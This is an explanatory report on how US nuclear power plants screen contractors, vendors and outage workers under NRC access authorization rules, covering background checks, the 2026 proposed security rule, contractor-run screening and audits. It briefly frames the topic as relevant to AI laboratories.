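# Screening contractors, vendors and outage workers at nuclear sites, and what it suggests for AI laboratories

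## Why nuclear plants admit outside workers, and who answers for them

Access authorization is how a US nuclear power plant decides who may, without supervision, enter its secure areas or operate its systems remotely. It applies to the plant's permanent staff and to the outsiders, often more numerous, who come for short maintenance periods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, writes the rules. The company that runs the plant carries them out and is responsible for the result. AI laboratories also depend on other companies' employees, including the staff of cloud providers, data contractors and outside evaluators, so they face a similar problem.

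### Refueling outages

Outside workers come mainly for refueling outages, when the operator shuts down a reactor to replace part of its fuel and do work that is impossible while it runs. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2023), these outages usually happen every 18 to 24 months, mostly in spring and fall, when demand for electricity is lower.

Outages are short, averaging 38 days in 2023 and 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), a post on a forum for nuclear workers, lists 22 refueling outages for that season, averaging 36.4 days, a week more than the 29.4 days that utilities had scheduled. Individual outages vary widely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Status Report* (2026) shows that Unit 2 at Quad Cities in Illinois went down on March 30, 2026,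 and was raising power again by April 24. Millstone in Connecticut had an 89-day outage in 2023.

Plants do a great deal of work in those weeks. One outage at Watts Bar in Tennessee involved about 10,500 planned work activities, including loading 88 new fuel assemblies, according to The Herald-News in *Watts Bar Unit 2 begins scheduled refueling, maintenance outage*. The work at Limerick in Pennsylvania included new generator components and cooling tower upgrades, according to the plant's operator, Constellation (2026). Constellation's Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland received a 151-ton transformer from Alabama during its 2026 outage.

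Permanent staff could hardly do all this in a month. Calvert Cliffs has a little over 800 full-time employees, according to Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs refueling outage delivers close to 90 million in upgrades* (2026). The BayNet, a local news site, reported about 1,200 additional workers for one earlier outage there, and Constellation expected about 2,000 for another, according to its *Calvert Cliffs refueling outage powers local economy*. NukeWorker, a trade site relaying a *Chicago Tribune* article of May 2026, reports over a thousand specialized contractors every 18 months at Braidwood in Illinois. These are round numbers from operators and the press, and the Calvert Cliffs outage counts date from when Exelon Generation ran the plant. Still, they all fall between about one and two thousand outside workers, who at Calvert Cliffs would outnumber the permanent staff.

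Bringing in workers for an outage costs less than employing them all year. A unit with a 35-day outage every 18 months needs its extra workers about one day in sixteen, so an operator who kept them on staff would pay most of them to wait. Many therefore travel from plant to plant. Westinghouse's *Fall Outage 2026 Opportunities* (2026) lists the plants that the large reactor vendor's staffing arm expects to staff in the coming season, and invites workers to send recruiters a "wish list" of the outages they want. A person who works this way, with access at each plant for a few weeks at a time, is a transient worker. Plants also compete for these workers when their outages overlap. On April 16, 2026, units in Arkansas, Arizona, Texas and Illinois were all down for refueling.

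### Insiders, licensees and the right to enter alone

Anyone a plant lets in is a potential insider, the security term for a person who can use legitimate access or knowledge to carry out an attack or help with one. A passive insider only supplies information, such as the layout of a building or the timing of patrols, while an active insider takes part, for instance by disabling an alarm or damaging a pump. The NRC's main concern is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. Fences and guards do little against a saboteur who already has a badge. An outage makes the problem harder because it brings in many newcomers at once to work on equipment that has to function after the reactor restarts.

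The rules divide the site into zones. The protected area is the fenced zone to which the plant controls entry. Vital areas lie within it and hold equipment whose failure could endanger the public. Two terms for a worker's status sound alike and mean different things:

- Unescorted access is permission to enter the protected or vital areas of a given plant without an escort.
- Unescorted access authorization is the certified finding that a person has passed the required checks. A person can hold it without having physical access to any plant.

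The company that holds a plant's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license is the licensee. Any other company whose employees work at or for the plant is a contractor or vendor. Under section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, a licensee may accept all or part of a screening program that a contractor or vendor runs. But only a licensee may grant unescorted access, and it remains responsible for maintaining, denying or withdrawing a person's authorization, even if a contractor or vendor did the screening. In *Access Authorization Programs*, the NRC applies the requirements to licensees "including their contractors, subcontractors and vendors", so they still apply when work is subcontracted.

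### What the rule demands, and of whom

Paragraph (c) of section 73.56 requires a licensee's program to provide "high assurance" that the people it covers are trustworthy and reliable, such that they pose no unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to national defense and security. That risk includes the potential to commit radiological sabotage. The Code of Federal Regulations does not define "high assurance" or "unreasonable risk" numerically. In practice, applying the standard means running a fixed set of checks on each worker's past, identity and psychological condition, after which the reviewing official, an employee of the licensee, weighs the results and makes a judgment. Paragraph (c) sets no lower standard for workers who will stay only three weeks or who are employed by another firm.

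Paragraph (b) names the people whom the program must cover:

- anyone to whom a licensee intends to grant unescorted access, or whose authorization it intends to certify;
- anyone whose duties permit them to take actions by electronic means, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's operational safety, security or emergency preparedness;
- anyone with a role in the plant's protective strategy, such as armed officers and alarm station operators;
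- the people who run the screening, including the contractor's or vendor's own reviewers.

A licensee may add others at its discretion, including contractors' employees, by designating them in its procedures.

The clause on electronic means extends the rule to people who may never visit the plant. An engineer at a software vendor several states away, whose job lets her change a setting that could impair a safety system, must go through an access authorization program just as the welder does. The test is what a person's duties allow them to do, regardless of where they work or who pays them. But the clause refers to taking actions, so it does not clearly cover someone who can read plant data remotely but cannot change anything.

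All of this concerns commercial power plants. Department of Energy (DOE) sites, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories, use a different system. Contractor employees there need a government personnel clearance, and a federal agency, not the company that runs the site, decides whether they are trustworthy.

### How the rule took shape

The NRC published the first version of section 73.56 on May 29, 1991, and issued a regulatory guide that year describing an acceptable way to comply. That framework stood for a decade. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, two anti-nuclear-terrorism advocates, Paul Leventhal and Dan Hirsch, wrote to the NRC's chairman asking for better vetting of nuclear workers, along with anti-aircraft weapons and National Guard troops at the plants. Lyman, who was Leventhal's colleague at the time, calls the chairman's reply a non-answer in *The NRC is Regulating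 Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026).

The agency tightened access in steps. It sent licensees advisories in September and October 2001 and turned some of them into formal orders in February 2002. On January 7, 2003, it issued an order on access authorization, effective immediately, which added compensatory measures to the 1991 rule. Until then, plants could admit some workers temporarily before all their checks were complete. Much of the order is confidential, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) later described the post-2001 measures only in general terms, as stricter access controls with "expanded, expedited, and more thorough employee background investigations". In April 2004 the agency endorsed a detailed implementation guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association for the companies that had to follow it.

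An NRC order binds only the licensees it is addressed to, and the agency had always meant to put the requirements into a general rule. It proposed one in October 2006, received 48 comment letters and held three public meetings. The final rule took effect on May 26, 2009, and existing plants had until March 31, 2010, to comply. Its access authorization requirements went beyond the 2003 order. The rule added the requirements for people who could do harm electronically, obliged reactor licensees to share information with each other, and expanded behavioral observation, the duty of coworkers and supervisors to report worrying conduct. It also required licensees to repeat criminal and credit checks on everyone with unescorted access. The access rule thus first covered remote workers 18 years after it was first published, in the same rulemaking that created the NRC's separate section on cyber security.

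### The 2026 proposal

The NRC is now revising the 2009 framework. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directs the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(g) directs it to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC responded with a proposed rule, "Modernizing Security Requirements", published in the Federal Register on June 26, 2026, with comments due by July 27. *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026) calls the 253-page document an "omnibus" overhaul. It covers drug testing and fatigue rules, the storage of spent fuel, physical security at reactors and the handling of classified information. Access authorization falls under physical security, and NRC staff named it again at a public meeting in July, according to *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed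 rules* (Nuclear News, 2026).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) estimates that the package would save $561 million over 30 years at a discount rate of 7 percent, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. The lower rate gives a larger total because it reduces the value of future savings less. Nearly all of the savings would go to industry, with between $3.4 million and $6.7 million going to the agency. The estimate covers the entire package, and the savings from access authorization are probably small compared with those from changes to guard forces and testing.

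The case for the proposal is that the old rules are too prescriptive, meaning they dictate too many of the steps a licensee must take. A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets the licensee choose how to achieve it. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh argued that the regulations reflect "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the agency can remove unneeded burden "without compromising security". New reactor designs strengthen this case somewhat, because rules written for large existing plants may not suit them. Section 73.56 already combines the two approaches by requiring "high assurance" as a result and then prescribing a list of checks.

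The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger plant security, rejects the whole rationale. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, said the proposed changes are clearly meant to save reactor owners money on security personnel and programs. He objected most to two of them. One would no longer require guard forces to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The other would let owners rely on local police instead of their own armed responders. But he welcomed stronger protection against theft for certain reactor fuels that could be useful in a weapon.

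Lyman supports his distrust of the industry with a record of mock attacks. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security in advance. This is good evidence that a plant can have a security program and still be insecure, but weaker evidence about worker screening, because the exercises tested guards against an armed assault, not whether background checks catch a saboteur. The NRC's claim that security would not suffer rests on the agency's judgment, because its summary of costs and benefits puts a dollar figure on the savings but not on any change in the risk of attack.

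As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a final security rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on July 6, gives January 11, 2027, as the planned publication date. Both the date and the content could change. Another rule under the same executive order, on contested licensing hearings, came out on November 3, 2026, almost three weeks earlier than the timeline listed, and the National Law Review, in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), noted that the NRC had dropped two of its more disputed proposals from the final version. Until a final security rule takes effect, licensees must follow the current section 73.56.

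## The checks a worker must pass before entering alone

A welder hired by a contractor for her first refueling outage has to go through a background investigation, a psychological assessment and a drug and alcohol test before she can enter the protected area without an escort. The contractor may collect much of the information, but the licensee's reviewing official decides whether to admit her.

Section 73.56 lists most of these checks but gives little practical detail. The industry's manual for existing plants, the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 03-01, is not public because it contains security-related information. The fullest public description of how screeners work is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), also called Regulatory Guide 5.95. The NRC wrote it for a lighter program at certain lower-risk reactors, so practice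 at existing plants may differ in places.

### Consent, personal history and identity

The welder must sign a consent form before anyone may start checking her past. The form also allows the companies involved to share her information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the companies must tell her that she can review what they collect and correct mistakes. She may withdraw her consent at any time, which ends her application. But the screeners finish any checks already under way and record her reason for withdrawing, and other licensees can see that she withdrew. A worker who expects a bad result therefore can't withdraw and apply to another plant with no record of the first application.

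She then fills in a personal history questionnaire about her jobs, her education and any time out of work. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, she also discloses her criminal history since she turned 18 and describes each legal action in detail. Screeners must warn her in writing that refusing to answer, giving false answers or hiding an earlier denial of access is sufficient cause to turn her down. So she can lose the job by leaving out an old conviction that the reviewing official might have excused.

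The other checks depend on confirming her identity, because a clean credit report or criminal record is useless if it belongs to someone else. At a minimum, the licensee or contractor must confirm that the Social Security number she gave is hers. The licensee must also compare her claimed identity with the fingerprint results, if available. The guide also includes comparing her appearance with an unexpired official photo ID.

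### Past employers

The employment check covers the three years before the worker applied, or the time since her eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. For the most recent year, screeners must contact every employer, however brief the job. For the two years before that, they contact only the employer she claims to have worked for the longest in each calendar month.

This keeps the screeners' work manageable when applicants change jobs often, as many in the building trades do, but it can miss a short job that ended badly. Suppose that in one month two years ago the welder spent three weeks at a shipyard and one week at a warehouse, which fired her for threatening a supervisor. The screeners would call the shipyard but not the warehouse, and they might never hear of the threat unless she disclosed the firing or a reference mentioned it.

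Screeners want to know why she left each job, whether the employer would hire her again and whether she was ever in disciplinary trouble. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide adds questions about policy violations and any legal action the employer knows of. Other ways of spending the time need their own evidence:

- For military service, screeners look at the type of discharge, the reason for leaving and any disciplinary record. A veteran can bring her own copy of the discharge form, but if it looks altered the licensee should withhold access and order a certified one.
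- For education, they confirm that she registered for classes and received grades.
- For unemployment of 30 days or more, the guide has them confirm her account with references or relatives.

Many employers don't answer. If one refuses, or fails to provide the information within three business days, the screener must document this and get confirmation from at least one other source not already used. The guide suggests a coworker or supervisor. If the screener can't find one, the welder can supply pay stubs, tax forms or union contribution records. The licensee doesn't have to delay her access while it waits for the employer's reply, but it should evaluate the reply if it arrives later. Screeners can keep a log of employers that never cooperate and skip them, as long as they check once a quarter that each one still refuses.

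These steps are part of what the rule calls a "best effort" standard. Under it, a worker isn't held up indefinitely because a former employer fails to respond, which matters when an outage lasts five weeks. But the substitute evidence is often much weaker. A pay stub proves that the welder worked somewhere, but not why she left. Even if an employer's policy is to confirm only dates of employment, the guide lets screeners count the check as complete, provided that what they have learned supports a favorable decision. The employment check is therefore better at catching invented jobs than at finding bad conduct in real ones.

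### Credit and references

For the credit check, screeners must evaluate everything a national credit-reporting agency provides, including entries older than the three years covered by the employment check. They must also look for misuse of Social Security numbers. Credit reports also list past addresses and employers, which screeners can compare with the questionnaire. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, a poor repayment record does not usually disqualify an applicant by itself, but it counts against them if, together with other information, it suggests a lack of integrity.

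For the character check, screeners interview people who know her. The rule excludes close family and anyone who lives in her household. The guide also calls for at least two "developed" references, meaning people she did not list. A screener might ask a friend she listed for the name of a neighbor, then call the neighbor. A developed reference should have known her for at least six months and been in contact with her during the last six months. Screeners ask about behavioral problems, crime and other signs of untrustworthiness. Developed references are an improvement on friends she picked, though those friends may well refer screeners to other people who like her.

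### Fingerprints and the FBI

Private employers cannot search the FBI's criminal records without legal authority. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, provides that authority for nuclear plants. It directs the NRC to require fingerprinting of people with unescorted access to a plant, or with access to Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified security information. The NRC published its fingerprinting rule, section 73.57, in March 1987, four years before the first access authorization rule.

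The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure in *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*. The licensee takes the welder's fingerprints and sends them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which passes them to the Attorney General for the FBI check and returns the results to the licensee. Her employer never sees the results, even if it ran all her other checks. According to the NRC's guide, only licensee employees who process access applications may view FBI records, a restriction based partly on a 1997 letter from the FBI to the NRC.

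The reviewing official must evaluate the entire record, but section 73.57 limits how the licensee may use it. A licensee may not deny access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown, though it may weigh such an arrest alongside other evidence. It may use the record only to decide on access, and not in a way that infringes First Amendment rights or discriminates by race, religion, national origin, sex or age.

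The licensee must show the welder her FBI record and give her at least ten days to start a challenge before it makes a final decision against her. If she challenges the record, the licensee cannot deny her access because of it until the FBI has confirmed or corrected it. This protects her from errors in the record, but she stays outside while she waits, so she could miss most of the outage even if she wins.

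Some people are exempt from the fingerprint check, including federal, state and local government employees who have already had an equivalent FBI review and people employed at the facility who hold an active government security clearance. People who never enter the plant, such as remote software engineers, still need a criminal history check, but section 73.56 calls for a local one, using records from a court or agency where the person has lived. That check could miss a conviction in another state that the FBI's files would show. The fingerprinting law covers entry and protected information, and Congress passed it long before the access rule covered remote workers.

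### Psychological assessment and drug testing

A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist conducts the psychological assessment. The welder takes a standardized test designed to find signs of personality disturbance or mental disorder that could affect her trustworthiness. The test has several scales, and a psychologist or psychiatrist sets the limits for each in advance. If her scores stay within those limits, the test is enough. If they show signs of disturbance that may affect her reliability, she must have a clinical interview.

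The Code of Federal Regulations requires the interview for some workers whatever their scores, including reactor operators, armed officers, people who search for contraband, people who can grant others access, and administrators of the plant's computer networks. Most of these workers could do unusual harm or let someone else do it. If the clinician finds a medical condition that might matter, medical staff have to follow it up. The results and a recommendation go to the reviewing official.

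The assessment screens for psychological disturbance, so it may miss a calm, healthy person who has a political motive or is being paid to do harm.

Drug and alcohol testing falls under the fitness-for-duty rules in 10 CFR Part 26. A first-time applicant must test negative for both within the 30 days before the licensee grants access. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added MDMA and more opioids, including oxycodone and hydrocodone, to the standard drug panel. Licensees may also test for other controlled drugs used locally. The NRC's June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let licensees use saliva samples for every kind of test. A worker who knows when she will be tested can abstain beforehand, which is one reason for random testing after she is granted access.

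The worker must also pass an exam on recognizing and reporting worrying behavior in others, and the licensee must tell her in writing that she has to report any arrest or similar legal action against her.

### The decision and the 30-day limit

The whole file then goes to the reviewing official, who judges whether it shows the worker to be trustworthy and reliable. Section 73.56 has no point score and no general list of offenses that automatically bar a worker. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, much of the official's job is to compare what she disclosed with what the screeners found and decide whether any difference was deliberate. Forgetting a two-week job probably wouldn't matter, but leaving it out because the employer caught her stealing could be grounds for denial. Under the guide, the licensee should also corroborate any anonymous accusation before using it to keep her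 out.

The official can reject the worker as soon as disqualifying information appears, but cannot admit her until every element is complete. This favors caution, but a complete file can still contain weak evidence, because a pay stub is accepted in place of an employer's reply.

The information in the file is valid for a decision for only 30 calendar days. The rule gives no reason for the limit, but it is probably there because the file describes the welder as she was on the day of each check. She could be arrested or fired the week after, and nobody at the plant is watching her until she is admitted. Other provisions fit this reading. Someone who already has access loses it after more than 30 continuous days outside any approved program. Under the guide for lower-risk plants, an applicant whose investigation runs past 30 days has to update her questionnaire to cover the extra time.

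The limit makes it hard for a contractor staffing an outage to time the checks. If the contractor starts too early, some of the information may expire before the official sees it, but starting too late means that one slow reply or disputed record can leave the welder waiting at the gate while the reactor is down.

### Foreign workers and the dispute over immigration status

The same checks reveal less about a welder who has spent her working life abroad. Her former employers may be hard to reach, and the FBI's files mainly cover arrests in the United States. If she has less than seven years of US credit history, screeners must try to get financial information from a relevant source in the country where she lived and document every attempt, but the rule does not require them to succeed. This also applies to US citizens returning from abroad. The reviewing official must then decide whether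 the available information is enough.

The identity check has an extra step for non-immigrant foreign nationals, people whom the United States has admitted temporarily for a particular purpose, such as study, business or a job. Section 73.56 requires validation of the status they claim, which has caused years of argument. The NRC has long held that this means consulting a reliable source beyond what the worker provides.

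The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026) describes two discoveries behind the agency's concern. In 2002, the agency reported that someone had used a fraudulent Social Security number and an alien registration card to gain unescorted access to a reactor's protected and vital areas. In October 2017, its investigators and the Department of Homeland Security identified several foreign nationals who had obtained access for work even though their immigration status did not allow them to work at a plant. The 2002 case is more serious for security, because a false identity undermines every other check. The people found in 2017 may have given their real names and only held the wrong visa.

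The law firm Pillsbury (2022) recounts that the NRC decided in February 2020 not to cite certain violations of the identity requirement while it prepared clearer guidance. When a draft appeared that March, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued that the agency was confusing two separate duties. Immigration law requires employers to verify that their workers are allowed to work, whereas the access rule requires licensees to verify who people are. A licensee does not normally check whether a contractor's employees are eligible to work. In May 2022 the NRC nevertheless published a version that required licensees to verify employment eligibility and treated a visual check of documents as insufficient. It then explained that it had published the wrong version by mistake, and put out a draft for comment instead.

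The institute commented again on July 14, 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Providing Comments*, dated September 11, describes the main issue without going through each objection. Some licensees wanted to validate immigration status without using government databases, and the commission's staff had held a closed meeting with them on July 30. In the response, the staff wrote that the institute's approach appeared reasonable and adequate to the credible risks. They promised to revise the guidance to address the institute's comments and, in the meantime, to renew the policy of not citing certain violations.

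The final version, Regulatory Issue Summary 2026-01, came out on February 2, 2026. It adds no new requirements and accepts several methods:

- A licensee can inspect the worker's documents and query SAVE, a free federal immigration database. Staff enter her name, date of birth and an identifying number, and usually get an answer within minutes. Sometimes the database returns a photograph to compare with her documents.
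- A contractor or vendor has no access to SAVE, but can use E-Verify, a federal system that compares an employee's paperwork with government records.
- A licensee can have a qualified expert examine her passport, visa or other documents, along with information from other sources, for signs of forgery.

If SAVE shows that a worker has temporary work authorization, the licensee need not check which kinds of work her visa permits. If it shows no work authorization, the licensee should normally refuse access for work, though a business visitor, for example, may hold a status that allows certain activities. In urgent cases, the licensee can consider bringing a worker in as an escorted visitor.

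The institute has the better argument on work eligibility. The text of section 73.56 concerns identity and immigration status, and having the wrong type of visa is weak evidence that someone is a saboteur. Expert document review is harder to defend as a substitute for a database. An expert may spot a forged visa, but a genuine visa can look valid after the government has cancelled it, and only a current record would show the cancellation. The same summary requires sources independent of the applicant, yet it seems to allow expert review, which doesn't meet that requirement if the expert looks only at the applicant's papers.

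The 2026 proposal would loosen the requirement further by removing the specific steps from section 73.56 and leaving a general duty to verify true identity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a June draft guide, contains the detail instead. Under it, licensees should validate a Social Security number or, for a foreign national, the claimed immigration status, and compare official photo identification with other reliable sources. For temporary foreign workers, they could use either a federal database or an expert.

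Much of the practical advice would stay the same, but its legal force would change. Licensees must follow a regulation, but they may depart from a guide if they can justify another way of meeting the general duty. The change would let a plant adopt a better identity check without waiting for a new rule. It would also make it harder for the NRC to cite a plant merely for omitting a particular step, and the agency spent six years arguing about omitted steps.

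### A lighter program for lower-risk plants

Some new reactors can use a shorter set of checks. In March 2026 the NRC finalized 10 CFR Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors, along with an alternative access program in section 73.120. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* limits this program to Part 53 plants that meet a separate security criterion. The June 2026 proposal would also open it to qualifying plants licensed under the older frameworks.

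According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide, a plant qualifies if it has no achievable "target sets". A target set is a group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious fuel damage and a release of radiation. The plant must show that its design would keep the public safe from an attack without counting on guards, alarms or operators to step in.

| | Existing plants (section 73.56) | Qualifying lower-risk plants (section 73.120) |
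|---|---|---|
| Employment history | 3 years | 7 years |
| Credit, references, FBI fingerprints | Required | Required |
| Psychological assessment | Required | Not required |
| Training to observe coworkers | Examination, then yearly refresher or retest | No formal course or examination |
| Criminal record update | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | Every 10 years |

Although the program is lighter, it covers a longer employment history because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) partly modeled section 73.120 on the rules for companies that hold dangerous radioactive materials. The NRC's guide is inconsistent about the length. Most passages call for seven years, but some describe verification for only three.

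Workers at these plants still have to report worrying behavior, and someone still has to observe them, in person or by video. But the plants don't have to provide the formal training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that a licensee could instead give staff minimal guidance, like the public campaign "If you see something, say something".

The NRC reasons that screening should match the harm a person could do. If no action by an insider could cause a serious release, the psychological assessment and formal training add cost and do little to protect the public. According to the NRC's guide, the existing rules provide sufficient assurance whatever the reactor technology, so the case for the lighter program is that it reduces the burden of screening and keeps it in proportion to the risk.

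The two programs also word their standards differently, though the difference is smaller than it seems. Section 73.56 calls for "high assurance" that workers are trustworthy, while the guide to the lighter program uses "reasonable assurance". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a footnote to its 2026 summary on foreign nationals, cites an earlier decision by its commissioners that the two terms are equivalent for deciding how much regulation is appropriate.

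Matching screening to risk is sensible, but it works only if the plant's own analysis is right. If the engineers overlook a way to cause a release, the plant's screening will be too weak for that risk. Insiders are among the people best placed to find such a flaw.

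## Letting contractors run the checks while the plant decides

The welder's employer may have done most of her screening before the reviewing official opens her file. A contractor that sends people to outages around the country can screen them itself, or pay a specialist company to do it, and offer the results to each plant. The plant may accept those results, but under the Code of Federal Regulations "only a licensee shall grant" unescorted access.

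Letting contractors run the checks saves the plant a lot of work before an outage. It also gives the checks to a company with an interest in the outcome, since a contractor that has promised forty welders needs forty to pass. The rules guard against this by leaving the decision to the plant and requiring the contractor to report unfavorable findings and open its records to auditors.

### Who may do what

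Section 73.56 divides the work as follows:

| Step | Contractor or vendor | Licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Yes, except FBI records | Yes |
| Evaluate it | Its own reviewers may assess a file | Its reviewing official must evaluate the whole file |
| Certify unescorted access authorization | No | Yes |
| Grant unescorted access | No | Yes |
| Deny either one | No, but it must share adverse information | Yes |
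| Withdraw either one | No, but it must report new adverse information the day it finds it | Yes |

A company that has applied for a license but doesn't yet hold one can also certify an authorization, though it can't grant access.

Because the licensee is responsible for the result, it can't assume that the contractor did the work. For example, if a contractor handled the identity check, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 draft guide advises the licensee to confirm, before letting the worker in, that the contractor validated her Social Security number or immigration status.

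But the official is judging a file that other people compiled. If the file records that a shipyard foreman spoke well of the welder, the official can't tell from it whether anyone phoned the foreman. Leaving the decision to the licensee protects the plant from a contractor's bad judgment, but much less from careless or dishonest fact-finding.

### What makes a contractor's program acceptable

The detailed conditions are in NEI 03-01, the industry's manual. The NRC's draft guide still endorses Revision 3, from the late 2000s, but Revision 4, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), is public. Revision 4 leaves the most sensitive criteria to a separate supplement and has blanks for some dates, so the procedures at a given plant may differ from it.

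Although a trade association wrote the manual, a licensee that includes Revision 3 in its security plan acknowledges that the NRC can enforce the manual like a regulation. Licensees have also committed to the manual through the agreement that governs the industry's shared database.

Under the manual, a licensee that approves a contractor's program must give the contractor the manual's latest edition and require the program to meet the same criteria as the licensee's own. The contractor must let the licensee and the NRC see its records on request. The licensee must also make sure the contractor corrects any deficiencies.

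The manual is less clear than the regulation about who certifies a worker. One passage gives that job to licensees alone, but others refer to a contractor certifying an authorization, and the manual's definition of a reviewing official includes contractors' employees. Section 73.56 doesn't list contractors among those who certify, and an industry manual can't override a regulation.

The contractor's most important duty is to report "potentially disqualifying information". The term covers nearly anything unfavorable, including a bad reference, a criminal record, a bankruptcy, or a mismatch between what the worker disclosed and what the screener found. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual sets out when the contractor must report it:

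- For a first-time applicant, it reports everything to the first plant that receives her.
- For a returning worker, it sends anything that licensees don't already know along with the request for access.
- While she holds access or an authorization, it tells every licensee concerned on the day it makes the discovery.
- After her access has ended, it tells any plant where the information would have mattered, again on the same day.

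The last duty means a plant could learn in the fall that it should have turned away someone who worked there in the spring, and could then inspect what she worked on. If the worker still has access, the licensee must end that access on the day it hears from the contractor or follow a set review process to keep it. A contractor that runs its own drug and alcohol program must also give same-day notice when a worker with access fails it.

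This arrangement works only if the contractor finds any unfavorable information about a worker. A screener who rushes and doesn't ask former employers awkward questions will have nothing to report to the plant.

### Specialist screening companies

Contractors can hire outside companies to do background investigations instead of employing their own screeners. The manual covers these companies, along with outside psychologists and drug-testing providers. One investigation company, Day & Zimmermann, advertises more than 10,000 investigations a year, online questionnaires and "electronic auditing for accuracy" in *Helping Access Authorization personnel do their best work better*. These are a seller's claims, but the volume is plausible in an industry that brings in a thousand or more outsiders for a single outage.

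So several companies may be involved in checking the welder for the plant. The contractor that employs her hires a screening company, someone at that company phones the shipyard, and a psychologist in private practice interprets her test. A company that does thousands of these investigations should get good at them, but if it trains its staff badly, the same mistake could end up in files at many plants. Under the manual, when a problem affects the background investigations of a whole group of workers, the licensee must correct it promptly, which may mean withdrawing the workers' access, and the other licensees that relied on the information must be told.

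### Screening the screeners

A dishonest screener could do more damage than one dishonest welder, because he could invent references for any number of people. Screeners also handle applicants' financial and medical details. Paragraph (k) of section 73.56 therefore requires a finding that the screeners themselves are trustworthy and reliable, and the checks depend on the job:

| | People outside the licensee's or contractor's direct control who collect and process information | People who evaluate applications, have access to the files or manage the databases |
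|---|---|---|
| Identity, credit, employment and character | Required | Required |
| Criminal history | Local check | Local or FBI check |
| Psychological assessment | Not required | Required |

Anyone in the right-hand column can instead belong to a full access authorization program. The column includes the psychologists who assess workers, so they have to undergo a psychological assessment too.

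The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual also requires the character check on a screening company's employees to include interviews with two developed references. Nobody may run an FBI check on employees who won't have access to a plant or to Safeguards Information, so the company has to rely on local records from where they live. If a screener leaves and returns within a year, the company needs to check only what they did in between.

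The lighter set of checks is hard to justify on security grounds. The person who phones former employers is best placed to make up their answers, and the people who later evaluate the file have no direct way of noticing. Paragraph (k) also sets no date for repeating the checks on a screener who stays in the job, whereas the manual requires new credit, criminal and psychological checks about every five years for the drug-testing program's staff. The difference is probably due to cost, and perhaps to the limits on who can get an FBI check, since screening companies employ many people who never go near a reactor.

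Even a thorough background check on a screener covers only his past. Someone has to review his work to find out whether he made the calls he recorded last week.

### The right to audit

The NRC oversees screening mainly through its licensees. A licensee has no automatic right to inspect a screening company's records, so the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to obtain that right by contract. Its contracts must let it audit the contractor, and any subcontractor that does screening work, at any time and without notice, and take away copies of any documents or data it needs. The contractor must put the same clause about access and copies into its contracts with subcontractors.

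Any contract with someone who collects and keeps personal information for these decisions must also require that person to keep it confidential. When its contract with a licensee ends, a contractor must hand over all the records it collected for that licensee. Otherwise a plant that changed suppliers could lose the evidence behind its own decisions.

The right to take copies matters because the manual also requires an investigation report to give the name and telephone number of each person who supplied employment information. An auditor with a copy of the welder's file can therefore phone the shipyard and ask whether the conversation took place. Unannounced visits also help, because the company has no time to fill gaps in its files before the auditor arrives.

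Licensees must audit their whole access authorization program every 24 months. They must audit a contractor's services every 12 months if its staff work off site or outside the licensee's daily supervision. Both intervals are "nominal", which under the manual means they can vary by 25 percent, so an annual audit could come as late as 15 months after the last one. A late audit doesn't push back the due date of the next one, so delays can't build up. Licensees are also supposed to audit more often where there have been problems or changes of staff.

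The auditors must be independent of the people who manage and run the program, and at least one member of the licensee's team must have practical experience with this kind of screening. The auditors report their findings, and the cause of each problem, to senior management. A contractor with an approved program must also audit itself every year under the manual, but its team doesn't need a member with that experience.

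Subcontractors are a weak point. Section 73.56 requires the licensee to audit a subcontractor's off-site services each year. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual lets either the licensee or the contractor do it, and another paragraph of the regulation seems to imply that contractors audit their subcontractors. If the contractor does the audit, the company checking the screeners also needs its workers to pass the screening.

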